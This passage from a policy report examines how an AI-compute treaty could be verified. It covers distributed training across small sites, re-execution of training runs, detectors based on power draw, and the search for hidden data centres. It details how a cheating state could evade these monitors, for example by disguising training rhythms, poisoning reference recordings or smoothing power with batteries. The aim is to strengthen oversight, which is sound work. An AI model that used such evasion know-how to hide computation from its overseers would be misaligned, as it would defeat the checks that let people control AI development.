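Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how a developer might evade that draft by spreading training across many sites, each with at most the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft allows without monitoring. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware in total could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two years over ordinary 100-megabit internet. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 34 sites, and a run of 10^26 would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. The model from that largest run would be only about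 as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre, partly because small sites lack the memory for a model of the right size.

The cost depends heavily on the speed of the connection. These are Rahman's estimates for a run of 10^25 FLOP:

| Connection at each site | Sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $31 million |
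| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

A very low limit would therefore be a serious obstacle if inspectors could enforce it. They could at declared sites, where they control the cables, although groups of 128 chips would need fewer partners than the small sites in the model. Rahman rejects speed limits as a remedy for hidden sites because nobody can stop a determined developer from buying a good internet connection. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either, because each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American household's upload speed, and could encrypt its traffic and vary the pattern.

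The limits officials have discussed are also much too loose. A proposal that grew out of a BIS request for comment would have limited chips' communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. That limit is 80 times the speed of the 100-megabit-per-second connection in Rahman's main case.

Rahman's larger figures are uncertain because they extrapolate to thousands of sites from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model. They also assume that the developer has enough training data and can avoid discovery for up to two years. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP needs little extrapolation, however, and two sites would be very hard to find. Slow-link training is therefore a severe problem for a treaty with a low threshold, but a much smaller one for a treaty aimed at the largest runs.

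Rahman favours remedies such as tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. Rahman would also require owners to register equipment by memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as slightly less than 16 H100s by speed, but they have about three times as much memory and can therefore train a larger model.

### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (working versions exist), "near-term" (only engineering remains), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype), and "speculative" (nobody has a clear way to build it). The last column below applies those ratings and the other evidence to a treaty between rival states.

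| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Other evidence | For a treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | Currently deployable | Depend on an honest provider | Usable now, as a supplement |
| Attestation by existing chips | Near-term; requires R&D against a hostile state | Blackwell now protects links between chips | After development |
| Complete signed logs | Requires R&D | No certificates for individual outputs on sale in September 2026 | After development |
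| Operation counts on the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters are easy to tamper with | After development |
| Taps inside a cluster | Not rated | No method yet for analysing the samples | Unproven |
| Gateway at the site's exit | Not rated | Slow software simulation only | Unproven |
| Speed limits in network equipment | Near-term | Training over slow links works at 72 billion parameters | After development, at declared sites |
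| Speed limits built into chips | Speculative | None | Unproven |

The only mechanism in the table that is usable now relies on the word of the company or state under inspection. If a treaty came into force before the other mechanisms were ready, inspectors would depend on access to the buildings, and the parties might have to switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator could cut the power to a whole monitored site from a single point. The risk of a shutdown would give a state that wanted to keep its chips running a strong reason to help develop better monitoring.

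## Verifying how chips are used by re-running work and measuring power

Inspectors can rely less on chips' own records if they repeat some of the declared work and measure the chips' electricity use from outside. Repeating the work, known as re-execution, tests whether a declared job is genuine. Power measurements help show whether the chips did anything else. Inspectors could use both methods on chips already in service.

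### Repeating parts of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. At the start, the developer gives inspectors hashes of its settings and ordered training data, so it cannot change its account later. During the run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the model's weights.

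Inspectors later randomly choose some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each one, the developer brings the first checkpoint, the data and the code to a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks that the material matches the hashes, repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The inspectors learn only whether the result matched.

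Scher and Thiergart say that re-running part of a training run can verify almost all of its properties, including the model's design and data. Inspectors could therefore calculate how many FLOP the run used and compare the total with the treaty's limit.

The amount of computing needed to check a run depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. Suppose checkpoints divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 stretches. If 1 per cent of the stretches are false, inspectors need 299 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, as with missing chips. Those checks would repeat 3 per cent of the run and take 1,000 H100s about 87 days. With 100,000 stretches, the same number of checks would take nine days, but the checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes at one terabyte each.

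A developer might try to forge the record of a run. Researchers have found forgeries that pass early versions of the re-execution test, and Shavit knew of no version that anyone had proved secure. A state could use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) offers tests that need less computing power, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's error rate or weights, and reserves re-execution for a small number of suspicious stretches of the run.

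Committing to the data in advance also fails in reinforcement learning, which is now common. The model learns from graded attempts that it produces during the run, so the data doesn't exist beforehand. Shavit had no solution for this.

Even if re-running a job produces a perfect match with its record, the developer could have trained a second model and not reported it. To catch this, Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and demand a training record that explained each hash. Shavit calculated that, for a state with 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run at least twice as large as a limit of 10^25 FLOP. With a limit of about 10^26 FLOP, inspecting only 60 chips a year would give the same chance.

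This remedy depends on firmware in chips that the suspected state controls. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited access could defeat the firmware, but hoped that inspectors would see the physical damage.

### Why honest results may not match

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so two runs of the same training gradually produce different results even when nobody cheats.

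Shavit's method therefore accepted a result that was close enough. But a cheat can exploit the small differences this allows, and they can add up to a substantial change in the model. For that reason, *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing training that a customer has paid someone else to do, requires every bit to match.

Exact matching has become much more practical in 2026. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that common inference software gave identical results on repeated runs if the chip type, software and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need the same model of chip as the operator. *Hawkeye*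 (2026) also reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on ordinary processors.

Checking for an exact match could also expose undeclared requests that an operator had run alongside the declared ones, because the number of requests often affects the rounding. This would not always work, since in Cankaya's tests inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens gave the same results regardless of the number of requests.

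In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and made training repeatable by fixing the order of every addition and of the training data. Anyone can repeat a training step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same bits. The model is far smaller than frontier models, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable. The same paper cites one case in which fixing the order of additions reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent, while Cankaya notes that DeepSeek reports a much lower overhead for its own system.

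A treaty could require declared sites to use software that gives identical results each time the same work is run, so rounding differences are no longer a good reason to think re-execution is impossible. However, none of these tests covered Huawei's chips, and a treaty with China would require the same work on them.

### Accounting for the remaining work

To look for undeclared jobs, inspectors can estimate how much work a site did and subtract what they have confirmed:

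unexplained work = work estimated from physical measurements − work confirmed by re-execution

Inspectors would then ask the operator to explain the remainder, which might be failed jobs, tests or inefficient software. They could re-run some of the jobs the operator offers as an explanation.

A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, it could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the estimate of total work could be wrong by 5 per cent, about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the work of 500 chips, could go unnoticed in that time. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 16 years.

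Electricity use is easy to measure to within 5 per cent, but hard to convert into FLOP that accurately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as unsolved the problem of calculating the best speed a given job could reach on a given cluster and the power it would draw at that speed. The paper implies that without this calculation, an operator could pass off hidden work as inefficiency.

### How much work a power reading can hide

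*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much the energy used per operation varies on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. The format of the numbers made the most difference, with the most precise format tested using about 13 times as much energy per operation as the least precise. Even within one format, the numbers' values changed the energy used by a factor of nearly two.

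An operator can therefore do its declared work more cheaply than inspectors have to allow for, and spend the energy it saves on something else. If the declared work consists of C operations, the hidden work H can be at most

H = [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden.

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

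For 16-bit declared work, the measured energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule. In the worst case, when the declared work used 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's total capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

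This is an upper limit, and it assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid operations equal to 41 per cent of capacity without changing the total energy used. Some of the operations that use the least energy only multiply zeros, so not all of that capacity would be useful for training a model.

Re-execution cuts the upper limit from 116 to 34 per cent because inspectors can measure how much power the declared work uses. The limit falls to 23 per cent if the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, as most training has done. But inspectors would also have to know the chip's clock speed, which they can't yet measure reliably from outside. Without it, re-execution leaves the limit at about 100 per cent. The lowest figure, 5.9 per cent, also requires the hidden work to resemble the two parts of a language model that the team measured.

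The table applies these percentages to the site with 10,000 H100s. This is only an illustration because the measurements come from single A100s and the team has no version of the formula for a whole site. Cooling and shared power supplies would add to the uncertainty.

| Work that could go unnoticed | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the site's normal output | 58 days | 19 months | 16 years |
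| 5.9 per cent of peak capacity | 20 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 23 per cent of peak capacity | 5 days | 50 days | 17 months |
| 41 per cent of peak capacity | 3 days | 28 days | 9 months |

Energy accounting could therefore support a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site of this size if most of the conditions hold, but not a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even in the best case.

### An experiment on one H200

Inspectors may learn more from the pattern of a chip's electricity use than from the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this in November 2026 on a single Nvidia H200. A current probe clamped around the chip's main power cable took about 200,000 readings a second. The recordings lasted 23.4 hours and covered 62 runs, which used a language model with only 168 million parameters.

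The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and being idle. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running it alongside inference. Kimpson also recorded work unrelated to AI, such as large matrix multiplications.

Kimpson trained the detector only on recordings of the declared work. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its pattern, leaving out the overall strength of the current. The detector scored each window by how unusual it looked. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows, taken a second apart, exceeded the threshold.

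The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training windows in every group, including all five disguises, although it had learned from no examples of training. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training in declared inference, using only the disguise in which training and inference alternate. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor caught all of them, typically three seconds after the training began.

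The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, a pattern that a large training run should cause. Nearly all of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and only 28 minutes were inference, which is too little to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

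### What happened with unfamiliar work

Honest work looked as suspicious as training if it was missing from the reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged every window of it. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, and almost continuously during work unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training.

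Those failures are at least obvious. A more dangerous failure occurred when the recordings that set the threshold included idle time but the recordings the detector learned from did not. The unfamiliar idle windows scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have thought it was working. An operator could cause the same failure by running training during the reference recordings.

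Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and regularly run known training to check whether the monitor flags it. This training has to resemble what a cheat might do, because a monitor can catch obvious training and still miss a disguised run. Inspectors should also make the recordings on several days, because a monitor using references from a few minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

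### Learning to recognise training

Another approach is to build a classifier that learns to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also measured the current of one H200, but with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which does not happen during inference.

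They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

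This approach can also misclassify honest work. When Kimpson tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on the November recordings, one labelled all prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but missed every window of the best-hidden training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy using the chips' own sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second. They tested nine types of Nvidia chip, in groups of up to eight. Training spread over several chips was easier to spot because the chips have to exchange data. But the owner can forge these readings unless the chip has tamper-proof hardware to protect them.

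### Detecting training from a site's power supply

A probe on every chip would be expensive, so inspectors might prefer one meter for a whole site. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at that rate. Inference serves requests as they arrive, so its power use has no such steady rhythm.

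*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It divides a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually. The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

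Of eight disguises, only an extremely irregular rhythm worked well. In its best form it hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of these runs within a day. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped this test however long it lasted. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same model quality.

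All the power readings in this study came from a computer simulation. Its model of training draws on published measurements, but nobody has checked its model of inference against a real site. Batch jobs and the chips' own power controls can produce power rhythms similar to those of training. Small training runs that a treaty permits would also set off the detector, because it cannot measure how large a run is. An operator could smooth the demand by putting batteries between the chips and the meter. Inspectors would then need another meter closer to the chips.

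| Study | Where the data came from | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | One H200, outside probe | At least 99.9 per cent of training windows flagged | At least 99.9 per cent |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, outside probe | 97 per cent accuracy | 48–88 per cent caught; at least 98 with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | One to eight chips, their own sensors | 98.2 per cent accuracy, disguised runs included | 43–87 per cent caught |
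| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site | At least 96 per cent of runs caught | 87 per cent caught within a day |

None of the four studies measured the power use of an entire real data centre. Their percentages are also not directly comparable, because each team chose its own disguises and Kimpson left out the kind that had worked best against the two classifiers.

### Honest operators and determined cheats

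A detector built from enough examples of AI training can usually recognise an honest operator's training runs, because they resemble other runs and are not disguised. A state that intends to cheat will study the detector first. It can buy the same chips and meters, test disguises in private for months, and use only one that works.

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and inspector for five rounds. New disguises often got past the existing classifier, and in the last round, when the evader could examine how the classifier worked, up to 94 per cent of the disguised training escaped detection. Once the classifier had been trained on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, but inspectors facing a real state could not train it on disguises they had never discovered.

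Disguising a training run takes extra computation, which gives inspectors more time to find it. If a disguise nearly doubles the computation required, a 29-day run takes about 56 days on the same chips. But a state might find disguises that need less extra computation, since the researchers tried only a few.

A treaty can make verification easier by limiting the kinds of work permitted. Kimpson suggests requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload is a violation or at least needs an explanation. That seems practical at a site that serves a few models. It would be much harder at a cloud data centre with thousands of customers, where the reference recordings would have to cover a wide range of work and be updated whenever the customers changed. The parties could therefore reserve some large sites for a short list of declared jobs, and rely more on re-execution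 and inspectors' access at the others.

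## Finding data centres that were never declared

Serial numbers, location replies, activity logs and power meters give inspectors evidence about chips that a state has declared. A state could pass every check at its declared sites while keeping other chips in a building it has not reported. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that, of the three tasks they set for inspectors, finding hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds.

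A determined state could probably hide a lot of computing power. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of more than 100 million by then. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 19 days.

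*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15 per cent. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would still be hard to know whether China had moved 5 per cent of its computing power to secret sites. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that would have been about 100,000, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 289 days.

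Whether such amounts matter depends on the treaty's purpose. Under Plan A, the declared projects keep growing and have far more chips than any hidden one. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's calculation that a state with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. But if a treaty forbids all training above a fixed limit, a hidden site could break that limit within weeks.

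### What satellites can see

Epoch AI, which maps large data centres from public sources, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images (*Methodology*). Even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls, which gives earlier warning. Permits often give a more precise address in countries that publish them.

Cooling is the most distinctive of these signs. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Operators usually remove that much heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Yet the site can fit into about 2,000 square metres. According to American figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per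 cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

An operator can cool 1,000 H100s with air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes also found on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings.

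| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | If nobody disguises the site | If someone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
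| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

The 10,000 figure relies heavily on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, because a classifier that could find 40 per cent of small sites would still miss all four about one time in eight. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample, or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for a search, because a rate of 1 per cent among a million buildings would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

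Koopmanschap and Barten caution that Clymer's is a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than published research suggests. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI expects to miss obscure data centres even in the United States, where permits and local news are easy to search. It also says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail, which suggests that recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look for one.

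### Electricity, sound and vibration

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre's demand stays high and fairly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern as data centres. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

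Many more legitimate sites resemble a small hidden data centre than a large one. One estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In its electricity use, a site with 100 H100s would also resemble millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Inspectors would need the electricity company's help to see any records of this use, and in the country under suspicion the company may take orders from the government.

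A state can also generate its own power. A cluster built inside a hydroelectric dam, for example, would have electricity and cooling water without needing a new grid connection or a cooling tower. Burying a site would hide it from satellites and aircraft. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over.

Instruments on the ground might pick up the vibration of fans and compressors in a buried site, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. They have to be close to the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding new ones. Rubber mountings and other damping could hide the vibration. Intercepting communications is unlikely to help much either, because a training cluster's distinctive traffic stays inside the building and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

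### People who know about the site

A hidden data centre needs people to order, install and repair its chips and to write the code that runs on them. A whistleblower among these people could give inspectors an address, photographs or the purpose of a training run, none of which a satellite can supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends confidential, narrowly defined reporting programmes and rates them as relatively simple and ready to implement. It also says that their effectiveness is unclear, because this depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

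The formula given earlier for finding missing chips can also be used to show how the chance of a whistleblower depends on the size of the team and each person's chance of reporting the site. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 20 has an 18 per cent chance of producing a whistleblower, and a team of 200 has an 87 per cent chance. But if the government chooses trusted people and watches them closely enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the larger team's chance falls to 18 per cent too. Assuming independence overstates the chance of a whistleblower, since one arrest could frighten everyone else into silence.

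Money and protection might make people more willing to report. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but gives them a low rating against states, because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach people working on a secret government project in another. An engineer on such a project would have to send the information abroad and would probably need to get their family out of the country.

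Interviews do not depend on anyone coming forward. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres and question them about their work. For finding hidden sites, the most useful questions might be about absent colleagues. If a dozen specialists in large training runs have left a company and nobody can explain where they went, inspectors have a lead. They can also compare separate accounts of the same equipment transfer.

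However, a well-rehearsed group can lie consistently, and the people who know most may never appear on the list of staff to interview. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that better lie detection might help, but warns that governments could abuse the technology, for instance to find whistleblowers.

National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, break into computers and follow money without the suspected state's permission. Tracking payments looks particularly promising against companies. Rahman estimates that a developer limited to sites of 16 H100-equivalents would need about $441 million of hardware to match the computation used for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. A buyer could split that into many small orders, but banks already look for customers who divide up payments to stay below reporting limits. A government, however, could hide the same spending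 in a military budget.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap and flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will meet their sources, which could make those sources harder to protect.

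Intelligence is also hard to use as evidence under a treaty. An agency may be sure of a site's location but unable to show other governments how it knows without endangering the source. Those governments would have to trust a rival's accusation or find a way to check it.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

A challenge inspection combines the two kinds of method that Wasil and colleagues distinguish, those that need little or no access and those that the suspected state must approve. One party uses satellites, records or an informant to identify a building, and inspectors then visit it at short notice. That party need not reveal how it identified the building, because the inspectors can see for themselves whether it contains racks of AI chips. If it does, they can compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and ask where the chips came from.

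Smaller sites need shorter notice of an inspection because they can be emptied faster. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and removing them along with the cables and chillers would take time and attract attention. A hundred H100s fill only 13 servers, which a lorry could remove overnight. At a small site, inspectors might have to ask other governments to watch the exits by satellite as soon as they announce the visit.

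Inspections are a poor way to find undeclared data centres without good leads. Suppose satellite images and electricity records narrow the search to 200 buildings, one of which holds the secret cluster, and the treaty allows 18 visits a year. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 9 per cent chance of visiting the right building that year. If an informant narrows the list to 20, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

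Rahman cites an annual figure of 18 for American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities. The two countries had declared the sites inspected, so these visits are a better precedent for short-notice inspections than for entering a building whose purpose the owner disputes.

The most suspicious buildings may also be the hardest to enter. In an online discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that national security agencies would keep inspectors out of classified sites. Another suggested punishing countries that refuse. But an honest state also has reasons to keep a rival out of a military laboratory, so a refusal doesn't prove cheating. As a compromise, a state could let inspectors measure the electricity entering the building and the heat leaving it. If a laboratory never uses more than a megawatt, it can't be running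 more than about 1,000 H100s.

Rahman thinks challenge inspections are particularly useful against training spread across many small sites, because equipment found at one may reveal the others. But with newer training methods, a run can continue after losing some sites, and the first raid would alert the operator, who could then clear out the rest. Inspectors should therefore identify as many of the sites as they can, then inspect them all at the same time.

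### Combining methods

Three methods that each find an undeclared site half the time will together find it 87.5 per cent of the time, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the state has a disguise that defeats all three, the combined chance falls to 52.5 per cent (0.6 × 87.5), hardly better than the 50 per cent chance from one method that the disguise does not affect.

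Satellite and aerial images both show only the outside of a building, so combining them helps less than combining satellite images with electricity records, which can reveal a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse but uses far more power than one. The site inside the dam would be hidden from both satellite images and electricity records. Its builders would still need chips and staff, so a single disguise would be less likely to hide it from a search that combined satellite images with sellers' records and informants.

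### Why the search gets harder every year

The sizes discussed so far are what a cheat would need today, but training keeps getting more efficient. Rahman cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that pretraining, the main stage of training, becomes about three times as efficient each year. That estimate predates much of the current use of AI in AI research, so the rate may now be higher. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, efficiency gains would slow to about 50 per cent a year.

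The table applies these two rates to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train when the treaty is signed. The times are for 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent efficiency.

| Years after signing | Threefold improvement a year | Time needed | 50 per cent improvement a year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 10^25 FLOP | 289 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 96 days | 6.7 × 10^24 | 193 days |
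| 3 | 4 × 10^23 | 11 days | 3.0 × 10^24 | 86 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10^22 | 1 day | 1.3 × 10^24 | 38 days |

A cheat could use the improvement to build a smaller site instead of finishing sooner. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP in 289 days takes 100,000 H100s, which are difficult to hide. After about two years at the faster rate, or nearly six at the slower rate, 10,000 would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time. A site of that size would be at the limit of what satellites reliably find. Better chips also make sites harder to find, because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building.

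A cheat could do without a large building by distributing training across many small sites. Rahman calculates that 34 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each could complete a 10^25 FLOP run. Each site would draw a fraction of the power of the 100-chip container, which already has no distinctive sign. The cheat's main remaining weakness would be the people needed to install and maintain the equipment at every site.

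The threat is smaller for a treaty that targets only the largest models. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale and used specialised AI chips. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors would have to search every home, but it doesn't help a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which two small sites could exceed.

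Heavier use of inference also weakens the threshold. Rahman notes that developers can get some of the benefit of a larger training run by letting a model use more computation for each answer. If the treaty restricts only training, a state could therefore legally train a model just below the limit and use its remaining chips to run it for longer on each answer. The loophole in inference-only chips applies here too, since a declared inference site could produce the practice attempts for reinforcement learning at a hidden site.

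### Lowering the threshold or limiting research

The parties could respond by lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. At the faster rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within three years to keep covering the model in the table. The parties could agree a schedule in advance, but nobody knows how fast efficiency will improve. Reviewing the threshold every year instead would give each party a regular chance to obstruct.

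A lower threshold is also harder to enforce because small sites are hard to detect. It would bring thousands more data centres under inspection, most of them used for nothing dangerous. If inspectors cannot find sites with 1,000 chips, the lower limit would burden honest operators without stopping cheats.

Rahman's proposal to register clusters by memory as well as speed is a more limited change. With a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, a cheat would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, and would pay roughly 50 per cent more for a 10^25 FLOP run. Rahman accepts that evasion would still be possible. The limit would help mainly because running more sites takes more purchases and more staff, which creates more chances of a tip-off.

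The alternative is to slow research that reduces the computing power needed for training, as the research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. Plan A would also heavily restrict progress in algorithms, while letting declared computing power grow. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a defender of this approach argues that a secret project can pick up new algorithms from the rest of the world, but not chips. More declared chips therefore leave the secret project further behind, while better published algorithms help it catch up.

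Critics have objected to both parts of this plan. One reader asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. It would probably do so slowly with few chips and researchers, but AI models capable of research could make up for the shortage of people. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls the growing stock of declared chips "dry tinder", because governments could quickly use it for dangerous research if the agreement broke down. Limiting chips as well would reduce that danger, but also the declared projects' advantage over a hidden one.

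Slower research would also make long secret runs more worthwhile. When chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a project that starts later can overtake one that has been running for years. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

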